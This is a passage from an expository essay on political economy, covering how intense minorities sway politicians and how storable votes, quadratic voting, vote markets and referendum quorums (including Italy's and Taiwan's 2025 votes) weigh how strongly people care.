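Bouton and colleagues estimated the size of the gun-rights minority in each state from subscriptions to two gun magazines. Democrats moved towards gun rights before an election only in states with a middling number of subscribers. The average change of 10 points may understate the minority's influence, because it doesn't capture states where gun owners are strong enough to keep a Democrat on their side for the whole term.

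Democrats who were retiring, or who had won their last election by more than about 42 points, did not move significantly. This supports the idea that the others feared losing their seats. But each of these groups had only 14 senators in the gun data, too few to rule out that those in safe seats moved as much as everyone else.

Campaign money is a less likely explanation. Lobbying on guns cost about 2% as much as lobbying on finance or health.

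Bouton and colleagues explain the lack of change on reproductive rights by assuming that equally strong minorities cancelled each other out. Cassese, Ondercin and Randall cast doubt on this assumption in *Abortion Attitudes and Polarization in the American Electorate*. Using national election surveys, they found that the Republican Party historically had the larger intense minority, but that this pattern shifted around the time the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Senators may have kept their positions because most people with intense views on abortion already supported the party that agreed with them, so a Democrat who voted against abortion rights would have won over few of its intense opponents. People with intense views have more influence on their own party, which needs them to turn out.

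### How candidates learn who cares

Bouton and colleagues assume that politicians know how strongly each group feels. In *Frustrated Majorities*, the political scientist Seth Hill (2022) asks how politicians find out. In his model, candidates want only votes and know which side each person is on, but not how much each person cares.

In an example with three voters, two are in the majority with an intensity of 1 each, and one is in the minority with an intensity of 6. Other considerations, such as a scandal or a good speech, can shift each voter's view of the candidates by −10 to +10. If only one candidate sides with the minority voter, that voter's chance of voting for the candidate rises from 50% to 80%, while each majority voter's chance falls from 50% to 45%. That candidate can therefore expect 1.7 votes, against 1.3 for the other. Candidates gain by siding with the minority voter whenever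 that voter's intensity exceeds the other two voters' combined, so if they knew everyone's intensity they would pick the utilitarian choice.

Now suppose each voter has a 25% chance of having an intensity of 6 and otherwise has an intensity of 1. Voters can show they care intensely by volunteering, donating money, writing letters or going to public meetings. In one equilibrium in Hill's paper, everyone with an intensity of 6 takes action that lowers their utility by 0.5625, and nobody else does. Candidates side with the minority voter only if she acts and neither majority voter does.

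The chance that neither majority voter cares intensely is 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.5625. If the minority voter has an intensity of 6, acting is worth 0.5625 × 6, or about 3.4, which is far more than the 0.5625 she gives up by acting. If her intensity is 1, acting is worth only 0.5625, so she gains nothing by pretending to care intensely.

This sometimes gives the minority its way, but the effort can outweigh the benefit of the better decision. The minority voter wins 14% of the time. Each time, she gains 6 and the other two lose 2 between them, so the better decisions are worth 0.56 on average. The three voters together spend 0.42 on political action, which leaves a net gain of 0.14. If the intensity were 4, better decisions would be worth only 0.28 and political action would lower total welfare. The break-even intensity is 5, which matches the threshold Hill reports. Even above it, the majority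 is worse off than if nobody could signal, because it sometimes loses and sometimes has to spend effort to avoid losing.

In a large electorate, each person would rather leave writing letters and attending meetings to others. Olson described the same problem in organised groups. Hill solves it by assuming that candidates believe a group cares intensely only if every member acts. This makes each member's effort matter, but no sizeable group could get every member to act in practice.

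### Stem cells, Sandy Hook and the evidence for signalling

*Politicians Side with Intense Minorities* (2022), a chapter in Hill's book, describes two case studies. In the early 2000s, majorities of Americans supported federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, but policy stayed restrictive for most of the decade. The second case began in December 2012, when a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Polls showed about 90% support for wider background checks on gun buyers, but the Senate rejected them in April 2013. President Obama asked, "How can something have 90% support and yet not happen?" He answered that opponents of the checks stayed focused on the issue at election time. Hill found that opponents of new gun laws appeared to have shown how strongly they felt through political action that took time, effort or money.

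However, 54 of the 100 senators voted for the background checks, which failed because Senate rules required 60 votes. The supermajority rule therefore partly explains the defeat. The intense minority needed to hold only 41 senators, which is much easier than winning more than half.

Congress passed a gun law in June 2022, after almost three decades of failure. McDermott and Jones (2022) note that negotiators left out several measures that were more popular, including universal background checks, which 89% of people supported in a poll that month. Of the fifteen Republican senators who voted for the law, only two were running for re-election that year. This fits the idea that politicians find it easier to defy an intense minority when they are further from an election, although one law is weak evidence.

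Hill also studied Seattle, which in 2017 began giving residents publicly funded vouchers to donate to candidates in city elections. He chose it because his theory and three older accounts of political participation imply different things about who would use the vouchers. Another chapter, *Issues of Intensity Explain Vote Choice* (2022), examines whether people's strongest concerns influenced their votes in the 2016 presidential election. The theory depends on this, because an intense minority has no leverage if its members vote for the same party regardless.

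### The criticism and Hill's reply

Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023), reviewing *Frustrated Majorities*, found the model well constructed but doubted that it describes real campaigns. They questioned the assumption that candidates know what people want but not how much they want it. Politicians often misjudge public opinion, partly because they infer it from the letters and donations that are supposed to show how strongly people feel. A candidate who hears mainly from opponents of a law may conclude that most people oppose it. The majority would then lose because the candidate mistook it for a minority, and Hill's argument that a majority's defeat can improve welfare would not apply.

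In *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie's Review*, Hill replied that his main result doesn't depend on candidates lacking information, because even candidates who knew everyone's position and intensity would sometimes side with a sufficiently large and intense minority. That is true in the model, as the three-voter example shows. It means that vote-seeking politicians can have a good reason to disappoint a majority, but not that they usually have one when they do. Hill agreed that candidates who infer positions from intensity deserve separate study.

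The reviewers also asked whether anyone can measure intensity well enough to predict which majorities will lose, rather than explain the losses afterwards. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) asked Americans about ten policies in one of three ways, then gave them chances to act, such as donating to a gun-control group or writing to a senator. Asking how strongly people felt predicted their actions reasonably well. Also asking how important each issue was to them improved the predictions, and having them divide a limited number of credits among the ten issues improved them most consistently. Surveys can therefore measure intensity before a decision, at least as a willingness to take small actions.

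The actions themselves are harder to compare. Goidel and colleagues asked whether making a donation demands as much of a person as sending an email, and what to conclude about people who don't have the means to do either. Hill argues that $1,000 from a billionaire is a weaker signal than $1,000 from someone living from one payday to the next, so rich people would have to give more to show the same intensity. But this depends on politicians discounting the billionaire's donation, and a candidate who needs money for advertising has good reason not to.

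Some political action also harms other people. Goidel and colleagues mentioned protests that turn violent, and Hill accepted that such harm would raise the intensity at which signalling becomes worthwhile. He added that he does not necessarily think it is good when majorities lose.

### Votes that can be moved

In the model by Bouton and colleagues, the number of votes a group can move depends on

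number of people × intensity × share who know what the politician did × share close to switching.

The first two terms together are the group's total intensity. Bouton and colleagues assume that the last two are the same for every group, and Hill likewise assumes that everyone's vote is equally responsive to intensity. With these assumptions, a politician who cared only about votes would pick the utilitarian choice. If the last two terms differ between groups, the politician may pick the wrong option, much as unequal voting costs can produce the wrong winner in a referendum.

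In the 70/30 example, the law's opponents were seven times as likely to switch as its supporters. Suppose each supporter has one unit at stake. If opponents are more likely to switch because they each have seven units at stake, their total is 210 against the supporters' 70, and the candidates are right to oppose the law. But opponents would also be seven times as likely to switch if they had only twice as much at stake, were twice as likely to know the candidates' positions and were 1.75 times as likely to be close to switching. The law would still fail, but it should pass, because its supporters would have 70 units at stake and its opponents 60.

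Single-issue organisations can widen the difference in knowledge by telling their members how each legislator voted. Party loyalty, by contrast, weakens a group's influence. Politicians can win or lose few votes from a group that always votes for the same party, however much it has at stake, and the same is true of people who live where one party always wins.

The Senate evidence cannot show whether gun owners or environmentalists deserved their influence, because Bouton and colleagues did not measure what anyone stood to gain or lose. They simplified their model by setting the majority's intensity to zero, so a lone intense minority deserves to prevail by assumption. In reality, people who mildly support background checks may have more at stake than they realise, as a tenant does when she ignores a council election that will determine her rent.

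## Ballots that record intensity: storable votes and quadratic voting

Turnout and lobbying reveal intensity only indirectly, and both favour people who find them easy. Asking people directly to rate how much they care invites exaggeration. In a vote on a single proposal without payments, someone who wants the proposal to pass will report whichever number gives it the best chance, whatever their true intensity. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, show that people therefore answer honestly only if every number on the same side gives the proposal the same chance of passing, averaged over what the others might report. A voter with an intensity of 3 then has no more influence, on average, than the same voter would have with an intensity of 1.

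Voters therefore have to give something up to cast a strong vote. Under storable votes, they give up influence over other decisions. Under quadratic voting, they give up money or credits, and each extra vote costs more than the one before.

### One bonus vote and three referendums

*Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposes a rule for committees that meet regularly, such as the European Central Bank's rate-setting council. Each member gets one vote per meeting and can save it for a later one. In the simplest case there are two members and two meetings, and each member's intensity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At the first meeting, members do best to vote if their intensity is above ½ and save the vote otherwise. A member who cares a lot then wins 87.5% of the time and one who cares little wins 62.5% of the time. If nobody could save votes, both figures would be 75%. Members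 lose nothing at the second meeting, where their chances still average 75%.

Casella proved that members of a two-person committee always gain from being able to save votes. She found exceptions in larger committees, but expected saving votes to help if the committee was big enough, preferences were not too polarised or there were many meetings. In *Qualitative voting* (2012), Hortala-Vallve independently developed a similar rule in which people divide a fixed number of votes among several issues at once. With two voters, two issues and evenly spread intensities, no other rule that gives voters a reason to vote truthfully does better.

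For referendums, Casella and Gelman (2008) reduced the idea to a single bonus vote. Everyone casts one regular vote on each question and adds the bonus vote to one question of their choice. More bonus votes would make little difference in a large electorate, because voters would do best to put them all on the same question.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people holds three referendums on the same day, and everyone votes. Each voter has an intensity of 3 on one question and 1 on the other two. The 400 cyclists care most about a new cycle path, which everyone else opposes. The 300 stallholders care most about a night market, which everyone else opposes. The 300 parents care most about a playground, which the cyclists also support and the stallholders oppose.

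| | Cycle path | Night market | Playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total intensity, for and against | 1,200 and 600 | 900 and 700 | 1,300 and 300 |
| Ordinary votes | Fails, 400 to 600 | Fails, 300 to 700 | Passes, 700 to 300 |
| With one bonus vote each | Passes, 800 to 600 | Fails, 600 to 700 | Passes, 1,000 to 300 |

All three proposals should pass by the utilitarian standard. With the bonus vote, the cycle path passes but the night market still fails. The bonus vote can at most double a group's votes, so a minority needs more than a third of the voters to win, even if the majority uses all its bonus votes on other proposals.

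A bonus vote worth 1.5 regular votes would let the stallholders win by 750 to 700. But a bonus vote shows only which question people care about most, not how much more they care about it. The stallholders would cast the same votes if their intensity on the market were only 2. Their total intensity would then be 600 against 700, and the market should fail.

For *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) asked voters in student elections at Columbia University where they would have used a bonus vote. They estimated that when the minority felt especially strongly, it would win at least one contest 15–30% of the time, and that total welfare would rise in 85–95% of those cases. When both sides cared equally, the effect was smaller and less predictable but positive on balance.

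Other rules give people more say in a second decision if they lost or sat out the first. *Balanced Voting* (Gersbach and Wickramage, 2015) describes a rule under which a society first chooses a general direction, such as whether to keep nuclear power, and then settles the details. Only people who abstained or lost in the first vote take part in the second. In the paper's model, this rule produces higher welfare than storable votes if the group is large and some people care far more than others about the general direction. The comparison is a little unfair to storable votes because the version it uses gives each person one vote for the two decisions, whereas Casella's rule provides a new vote each time.

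Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026), in *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, worry that excluding the winners of one vote from the next could replace a tyranny of the majority with a tyranny of the minority. They would let the winners vote on the next decision with less weight, but this gives people a reason to lose on purpose. In one of their examples, four of five committee members support a project. One of the four votes against it, knowing that it will still pass by three to two, and so keeps full weight for the next decision. If two supporters do this, the project fails. The rule also compensates everyone on the losing side, including people who hardly cared about the first decision.

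### Why the price is the square

Under quadratic voting, x votes on one question cost x squared. Suppose a voter gains v if the preferred option wins and thinks that each vote raises its chance of winning by p. The voter chooses the number of votes that maximises

pvx − x².

One more vote brings an extra gain of pv and an extra cost of about 2x. These are equal when

x = pv/2.

If p is the same for everyone, a person with three times the intensity buys three times as many votes. In the 600/400 example, A's supporters buy 600 × p/2 = 300p votes and B's supporters buy 400 × 3p/2 = 600p. B wins by two to one, which is also the ratio of the total intensities.

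Other prices don't have this property. If every vote cost the same amount, a voter would buy either none or as many as possible, depending on whether pv was above the price. If x votes cost x cubed, the number bought would rise with the square root of intensity. Four hundred people with an intensity of 2 would cast as many votes as about 566 people with an intensity of 1, so they would lose to 600 such people despite having more at stake in total.

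When voting costs are evenly spread, raising turnout gets more expensive in much the same way as buying votes does under quadratic voting. If costs run evenly from $0 to $100, turning out 10% of a group means bringing in people with costs of up to $10, which averages 50 cents per member of the whole group. Turning out 20% averages $2 per member, four times as much. This is why turnout followed intensity so well in Krishna and Morgan's model. Quadratic voting charges everyone the same prices, so a long journey to the polls no longer makes each extra vote more expensive for one side than for the other.

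In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) give the example of a park that is worth $100 to each of 10,000 people, while 11,000 others would each pay $2 to avoid it. Majority rule rejects the park, although it would bring a net gain of $978,000. If all voters see the same chance that an extra vote will change the result, quadratic voting approves the park by about 45 votes to 1. The organisers then divide the money paid for votes equally among the voters.

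When there are several questions, credits can replace money. Suppose the town in the earlier example gives everyone 99 credits. If people think an extra vote is equally useful on every question, each will cast 9 votes on the question they care about most, using 81 credits, and 3 votes on each of the others, using 9 credits on each. The cycle path passes by 3,600 to 1,800, the night market by 2,700 to 2,100 and the playground by 3,900 to 900. All three results are right, including the one the bonus vote got wrong.

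That success depends on everyone having similar stakes overall, because credits show only how strongly a person feels about one question relative to the others. If the cyclists and parents had ten times as much at stake on every question, they would still divide their credits in the same way. The market would still pass by 2,700 to 2,100, even though its supporters would have 900 units at stake and its opponents 7,000.

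### What Lalley and Weyl proved

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, a paper they revised in 2018, replaced the assumption of a common p with a full model of how voters respond to one another. They proved that the expected share of welfare lost through wrong decisions approaches zero as the number of voters grows. The result requires several conditions:

- There is one decision between two options, and people pay money for votes, including fractions of a vote.
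- Each person's intensity and preferred option are private and independent of everyone else's, but everyone knows the distribution they come from.
- The possible intensities have an upper limit on each side, and intensities close to each limit do occur.
- People act alone, and people with the same preferences and intensity buy the same number of votes.
- Near a tie, the result shifts gradually from one option to the other instead of switching at a single vote.

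The chance that an extra vote matters differs only slightly for almost all voters. When neither option has an expected advantage in total intensity, people buy votes nearly in proportion to their intensity. The number of votes each person buys is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the electorate's size, so it halves when the electorate grows 16-fold.

Suppose one option is expected to have more total intensity behind it, and the most that any opponent could have at stake is $10,000, which would buy one person 100 votes. If the favored option led by fewer than 100 votes, an opponent with very high stakes would find it worthwhile to overturn the result alone. If it led by many more, nobody could affect the result, and people would stop buying votes. In equilibrium, the lead therefore settles at about 100 votes, however large the electorate is. Lalley and Weyl found that a lone extremist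 still occasionally buys enough votes to win, but the probability of this falls in inverse proportion to the number of voters.

A lead of 100 votes among a million people averages one ten-thousandth of a vote per person. Anyone who spent $1 on a single vote just to make a point would cancel out the contribution of 10,000 others. As with the turnout theorems, a few people who enjoy taking part could outvote everyone who acts as the model assumes.

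There is less theory about credits. Casella and Sanchez wrote that no one had analyzed how voters would behave in equilibrium when they spread credits over several elections. They showed that votes follow intensity if people believe that each extra vote has the same effect. That belief can't be exactly true, but voters may not notice the difference.

### The test on four California propositions

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through an online job site to vote on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the November ballot. The propositions would have allowed bilingual teaching in public schools, made the police check and report the immigration status of offenders, lengthened teachers' probation from two years to five, and required a public vote on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion.

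All participants first voted in the ordinary way and then divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was. Casella and Sanchez used these points to measure welfare. They gave about half the participants one bonus vote and the rest a simplified form of quadratic voting. The second group could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5 or one worth 2, with no more than one vote on any proposition. Concentrating on a single proposition reduced the total weight of a participant's votes from 4 to 2.

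Neither rule changed the result on any proposition. The immigration measure came closest. In the bonus-vote group it lost by 129 to 125 under majority rule and by 181 to 170 with bonus votes, although its supporters had given it more points in total than its opponents had. In the other group it lost by 136 to 130 under majority rule and by only 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting.

To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group, allowing the same person to appear more than once. Every row of the table except the last gives averages over four assumptions about how people use their votes. The share of the possible welfare gain is 0% for a coin toss and 100% for the utilitarian choice on every proposition.

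| | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original sample, after checks | 306 | 313 |
| Electorates with at least one minority win | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the possible gain under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Share of the possible gain under the new rule | 85% | 98% |
| Electorates with a minority win where welfare fell | 11% | 31% |
| The same, using the votes people actually cast | 28% | 36% |

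Majority rule already did well, especially in the second group, which therefore had less to gain. When Casella and Sanchez combined the two groups and simulated how people would vote, minorities won at least once in 34% of electorates under quadratic voting and 18% with a bonus vote. Welfare fell in about one in seven of those cases under either rule. Majority rule captured 89% of the possible gain, the bonus vote 94% and quadratic voting 97%. None of these differences in average welfare was statistically significant.

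The minority wins are not a forecast for California, because each simulated electorate had only about 300 voters. The immigration measure was almost tied, so the random draw alone could change who won. Chance would matter much less in an electorate of millions with the same mix of opinions.

People in the test did not always vote as the theory predicts. Three-quarters of those with a bonus vote used it on the proposition to which they had given the most points. Under quadratic voting, 40% chose the single heavy vote, but only 24% should have, given their points. Casella and Sanchez found that quadratic voting worked better in their data if people also had to cast a regular vote on every proposition, which limited the damage from overusing the heavy vote. Both rules also reduced inequality in how often people won on the issues that mattered most to them.

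### Quadratic voting in use

In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to help decide which of more than 100 bills should get a share of limited funds. Each member had 100 tokens to spend. Taiwan has used the rule in its Presidential Hackathon, a competition for projects that serve the public, giving each voter 99 credits. Ten votes for one project would take 100 credits, so no voter can cast that many. Someone who casts nine has 18 credits left and usually looks for a second project to support.

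Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network, has used several voting rules to allocate rewards for past work on public projects. According to *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025), it used quadratic voting in the first round, the average of voters' choices in the second, and versions of the median in the third and fourth. An average is easy to understand, but a voter can shift it by naming an extreme figure.

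In all these cases, people divided money or chose among many projects rather than deciding between two options. The organisers could see the votes but not how much the outcome mattered to each voter, so these cases don't show whether quadratic voting chose better than ordinary voting would have. The clearest evidence that credits measure how strongly people care comes from Cavaillé and colleagues' survey experiment. Of the survey methods it compared, dividing credits among issues predicted people's later political actions most consistently.

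### Unequal wealth and markets for votes

When votes cost money, how much a person will pay depends on wealth as well as intensity. Suppose B's 400 supporters have three times as much at stake as A's 600 supporters, but are poorer, so a dollar matters three times as much to them. Everyone will then buy the same number of votes, and A will win 600 to 400, although B is the utilitarian choice.

Posner and Weyl, who had founded a company to sell quadratic voting, replied that the rising price of votes limits the influence of the rich, since someone who spends 100 times as much gets only 10 times as many votes. They also argued that the taboo against buying votes comes from the harm money does under ordinary majority rule, and that equal refunds return some of the money to people who bought few votes. But people get the refund whatever they do, so it makes little difference to how many votes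 a poor person can justify buying.

Ben Laurence and Itai Sher examined the ethics of quadratic voting in 2017. They concluded that it does better than majority rule by the utilitarian standard if people's preferences are unrelated to their wealth, but that majority rule may do better if rich and poor want different things. They also argued that any system of buying votes will be hard to make legitimate in an unequal society, even when it leads to good decisions. Giving voters equal budgets of credits removes most of this objection, but the votes can then no longer be used to compare one person's stakes with another's.

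An ordinary market for votes is much worse. A 2012 paper by Casella and other economists found that in a large electorate, a competitive market followed by a majority vote leads to lower welfare than a vote without a market. Economists had long expected such a market to improve results, because people who cared little would sell their votes to people who cared more. Casella and Sanchez explain that this fails because a vote, unlike a loaf of bread, is worth something to its buyer only if it changes the result, which depends on who holds all the other votes.

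In 2014, Casella and Sébastien Turban found that such a market also favours minorities too much. In their model, everyone knows how many people are on each side. Only the keenest person on each side tries to buy votes, and each tries to buy enough to control a majority alone. As the electorate grows very large, even a tiny minority's chance of winning approaches one half. Suppose 900 people prefer A, 100 prefer B and everyone has an intensity of 1. If B wins half the time, the group loses 400 units on average compared with majority rule. Quadratic voting discourages such takeovers, because one person who wanted 501 votes would have to pay for 251,001 units.

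### Groups that share the cost

The rising price of each extra vote restrains a rich voter, but it also gives people a reason to spread purchases across a group. One person pays $10,000 for 100 votes, while 100 people who buy one vote each pay $100 in total. A group of friends, a union or a company could gain a large advantage by agreeing that each member will buy a few more votes than they otherwise would.

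A secret ballot makes such an agreement hard to enforce, because each member saves money by breaking it. According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), Weyl showed in 2017 that the rule is somewhat robust to certain kinds of collusion and fraud. This is only limited reassurance for large electorates, where the theory predicts a very small margin between the two sides.

Another approach is to give coordinated support less weight. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) describes a crowdfunding platform's version of quadratic funding that gives less weight to donors who are connected to one another. Under ordinary quadratic funding, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so a hundred donations of $1 count for $10,000, while a single donation of $100 counts for $100. Since a quadratic vote total is the square root of a quadratic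 funding total, organisers could use the same adjustment for votes. They would need to know who is connected to whom, which is hard to reconcile with a secret ballot.

A person with several identities can gain votes without anyone else's cooperation. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. Under one proposed rule, an account with w tokens has √w votes. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one account has 100 votes. Splitting them equally among 100 accounts gives each account 10 votes, for a total of 1,000.

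Fees for opening and using accounts don't solve the problem of members splitting their tokens among several accounts. If each account costs one token, a member with 10,000 tokens does best by opening 5,000 accounts and leaving one token in each, which gives 5,000 votes. Raising the fee to four tokens cuts this to 2,500 votes, but someone with twice as many tokens still gets twice as many votes, as under one token, one vote. The square root therefore limits only honest members who keep all their tokens in one account.

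Bennett and colleagues replayed the ten most recent votes in each of five such organisations. By splitting tokens among accounts, an attacker could get between 1,172 and 4,039 times as many votes as with a single account. At Uniswap, a trading platform, an attacker could spend about $75,000 to win a vote with $300 million at stake. The same budget in one account would buy about 1/259 of the votes needed.

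A public election has a register of voters, so this attack threatens it much less. The token rule also differs from the one Lalley and Weyl studied. Token holders keep their tokens after voting, so their votes measure wealth and cost them only the fees. Even with perfect identity checks, an indifferent rich member would have more votes than a passionate poor one.

### Who chooses the questions

Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, found that a committee chair should not be able to exploit bonus votes by choosing the order of the questions, if all members know the full list. The chair might put minor questions first, wait for the others to use their bonus votes and then bring up the chair's own favourite. But each member can save the bonus vote for the question they care about most, wherever it comes in the order.

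The chair can still gain a little by always putting their top priority in the same place in the order. Other members then know where the chair will use the bonus vote and avoid competing there. In Casella's calculations, the effect on welfare was very small. Participants in her laboratory experiment rarely noticed that the order could be used this way, but they mostly used the bonus vote on their top priority, and their earnings were almost exactly what the theory predicted.

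The bonus vote itself mattered more than the order. Casella showed that a committee with an even number of members always gains from a bonus vote of the right value. Gains are harder to guarantee with an odd number, because majority rule never produces a tie and already works better. With three proposals and evenly spread intensities, her condition for a gain holds for a committee of five but narrowly fails for a committee of three.

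Choosing which questions go on the ballot is a greater power than choosing their order. Suppose an opponent of the cycle path adds a fourth referendum, on banning bicycles from the town centre. The cyclists have an intensity of 5 on the ban, and nobody else cares about it. Under storable votes, the cyclists now need their bonus votes to fight the ban, and the path fails by 600 to 400. Under quadratic voting, with 99 credits each, they would cast about five votes on the path instead of nine, and it would still pass by roughly 1,990 to 1,800. A few more threats of this kind would defeat it.

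### The case for plain voting

In *Why Voting?* (2018), Drexl and Kleiner asked whether a group still gains from measuring intensity after subtracting the money people pay. They compared voting with the pivot rule. Under this rule, everyone reports how much they would gain or lose from a proposal, and it passes if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the result pays an amount equal to the net loss this causes everyone else, so people always do best by reporting honestly.

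Suppose Ann would gain $3 from a proposal and Ben would lose $2. The proposal passes, and Ann pays $2. The money can't go to Ben, because he would then have a reason to exaggerate his loss and report $2.90. Somebody outside the group has to receive it, so Ann and Ben together end up $1 worse off than if they had rejected the proposal.

If each of two voters is equally likely to have any value from −$3 to $3, perfect decisions are worth $1 on average. The pivot rule makes perfect decisions but loses half of that in payments, leaving 50 cents. A vote that requires both to agree makes some mistakes but is worth 75 cents.

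Drexl and Kleiner proved that a plain vote is best under fairly general conditions. The rule must treat everyone alike, make honesty the best policy whatever other people do, need no money from outside and leave people free to stay out. Very strong preferences must also become rare quickly enough, as they do under a uniform or normal distribution. The best share of votes to require for a change is then

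(opponents' average intensity) / (supporters' average intensity + opponents' average intensity).

If opponents usually care twice as much as supporters, a change should need two-thirds of the votes. If both sides usually care equally, simple majority rule is best.

This answer works only if the group knows the usual intensities in advance. Drexl and Kleiner also consider a proposal that has the same expected number of supporters in two situations, but should pass in one and fail in the other because people's intensities differ between the two. The two versions of the 600/400 example have this problem, and no voting threshold can solve it. In a large enough group, the pivot rule does better than any threshold, because total payments shrink towards zero while the mistakes from voting do not.

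Quadratic voting returns the money to voters instead of wasting it, but gives up the guarantee that they can ignore what others are doing. Voters have to judge how likely an extra vote is to matter, and the result is good only if their judgements are similar. Drexl and Kleiner would accept some bad decisions to avoid relying on this, while Lalley and Weyl take that risk to get better decisions in large groups.

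Azrieli and colleagues studied groups that can't use payments. They found that if nobody knows in advance who is likely to have more at stake, a plain vote with the right threshold is the best rule that gives voters no reason to lie. With two voters, this remains true even when one is known to have more at stake, but with three or more, a rule that uses intensity can sometimes do better.

In their example, two members of a three-person group would each gain 10 from a reform or lose 100, and the third would gain or lose 1. Each member is equally likely to gain or lose, and the rule cannot depend on who makes which report. If members can only vote yes or no, the best rule is to require all three to agree to the reform, which is worth 2.625 to the group on average. If they can report how much they would gain or lose, a better rule also accepts the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, which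 raises the average to 5.

To remove any incentive to lie, the rule must also accept the reform after some bizarre sets of reports, including three reports of −100. These sets almost never occur if people tell the truth. If the third member falsely reported a loss of 100, the reform would fail when the other two want it but pass when both oppose it. Its overall chance of passing would stay at one in four, so the third member would gain nothing by lying. In effect, the rule lets the two people with the most at stake decide, without naming them.

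The organiser and the members have to know exactly how likely each intensity is for each person, since a small error could give someone a reason to lie. A homeowners' association deciding whether to renovate its pool might know roughly which members usually care most, but it is unlikely to know the exact probabilities. Azrieli and colleagues point out that a rule without payments cannot use intensity at all if honesty has to be the best policy whatever the others report.

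## Rules about turnout: quorums, thresholds and compulsion

A government can also keep the ordinary ballot and change the rules on turnout. It can disregard a result if too few people voted, require a larger lead to win, fine people who stay home, or pick the voters at random. None of these rules measures how much people care, so their effect on welfare depends on who stays home under each rule and why.

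### How opponents can win by staying home

A quorum is the minimum number of votes needed for a result to count. A participation quorum applies to all votes cast, and an approval quorum only to votes for the change. Governments use quorums mainly because they worry that a small, active group will change the law while everyone else stays home. According to Grüner and Tröger, the ancient Athenian Assembly made most decisions by simple majority but required a quorum of 6,000 citizens for some.

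Suppose that 350 of 1,000 eligible people want a change, 200 oppose it, and the other 450 don't care and won't vote.

| | Opponents vote | Opponents stay home |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against | 350 to 200 | 350 to 0 |
| No quorum | Passes | Passes |
| Participation quorum of 500 | Passes | Fails |
| Approval quorum of 250 | Passes | Passes |

With a participation quorum, the opponents lose if they all vote but win by staying home. Only 51 of them need to stay home, since that lowers turnout from 550 to 499. With an approval quorum, they gain nothing by staying home, because votes against the change don't count towards the 250 votes in favour that it needs.

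Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, describe the problem from one voter's point of view. Suppose a group of nine has a participation quorum of four, and two people are voting for a change and one against. Turnout is three, so the change fails. If another opponent votes, turnout reaches the quorum, the vote is tied at two each, and the change has a 50% chance of passing.

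A boycott also makes every abstainer count as an opponent. If all opponents boycott a vote with a 50% participation quorum, the change needs votes from half of all eligible people, which no minority can supply. In the 600/400 example, if B is the change, it would fail even if all 400 of its supporters voted. With an approval quorum of 250 votes, B could pass, but at 60% turnout its supporters cast only 240, so it fails in both versions of the example. This is the wrong result if B's supporters care three times as much, but not if they merely find voting easier.

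### Italy and Taiwan in 2025

On 8 and 9 June 2025, Italians voted on five questions, four about employment law and one about citizenship. The results would count only if more than half of eligible voters took part. *Referendum without quorum, 30% turnout* (Gagliardi, 2025) reported turnout of 30.6% within Italy and expected votes from abroad to lower the final figure to below 30%. *No quorum in referendum yet strong “Yes” vote* (Italy News, 2025) gave Interior Ministry figures showing yes votes of between 87.5% and 89% on three of the employment questions. So roughly 27% of eligible voters in Italy supported these changes and about 3% voted against them.

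According to Istituto Cattaneo's *Referendum 2025* (2025), past results and opinion polls had made it easy to predict that turnout would miss the quorum. The parties campaigning for a yes vote therefore treated the referendums as a large poll of their ability to mobilise people against the government. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum, government exults* (2025) describes how the governing parties celebrated the low turnout.

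The turnout figures don't show how many Italians stayed home on purpose. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship* lists lack of interest in the questions, and in referendums generally, among the likely reasons for abstaining. Only two of the ten non-constitutional referendums of the past thirty years had reached the quorum. Turnout was highest in Tuscany, where only 39.1% voted.

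Deliberate abstention is easier to see in Italy's 2005 referendums on stem-cell research and fertility treatment. Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, call this the clearest Italian case. Catholic bishops encouraged people to abstain, and only about a quarter of the electorate voted. About 88% of those who voted wanted to remove limits on research, but the limits stayed.

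Taiwan has an approval quorum. On 23 August 2025, it voted on whether the Maanshan nuclear plant should continue operating once the authorities had confirmed it was safe. According to the broadcaster TVBS, yes votes had to outnumber no votes and equal at least 25% of the 20,002,091 eligible voters, or 5,000,523. Election commission figures published by IFES (2025), which tracks elections, show 4,341,432 votes for and 1,511,693 against. The proposal won 74% of the valid votes but fell 659,091 short of the quorum. Turnout was 29.53%, according to Focus Taiwan (2025).

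Italy's yes campaign won a larger share of the electorate than Taiwan's did, and would have met Taiwan's 25% requirement. But under that rule, Italian opponents would have had more reason to vote, and nobody knows how many would have. About 7.5% of eligible voters in Taiwan voted no, compared with about 3% in Italy, as one would expect if an approval quorum discourages opponents less. However, the two countries were voting on very different questions.

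Anti-nuclear campaigners in Taiwan took the abstention of more than 70% of voters to mean that people didn't want the plant, according to bne IntelliNews' *Taiwan’s vote to switch on nuclear power falls short*. Many abstainers may not have cared. If so, the proposal's supporters probably had more at stake in total than its opponents did, but under the quorum, abstentions counted against the proposal whether they came from opponents or from people who didn't care.

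### Does an approval quorum solve the problem?

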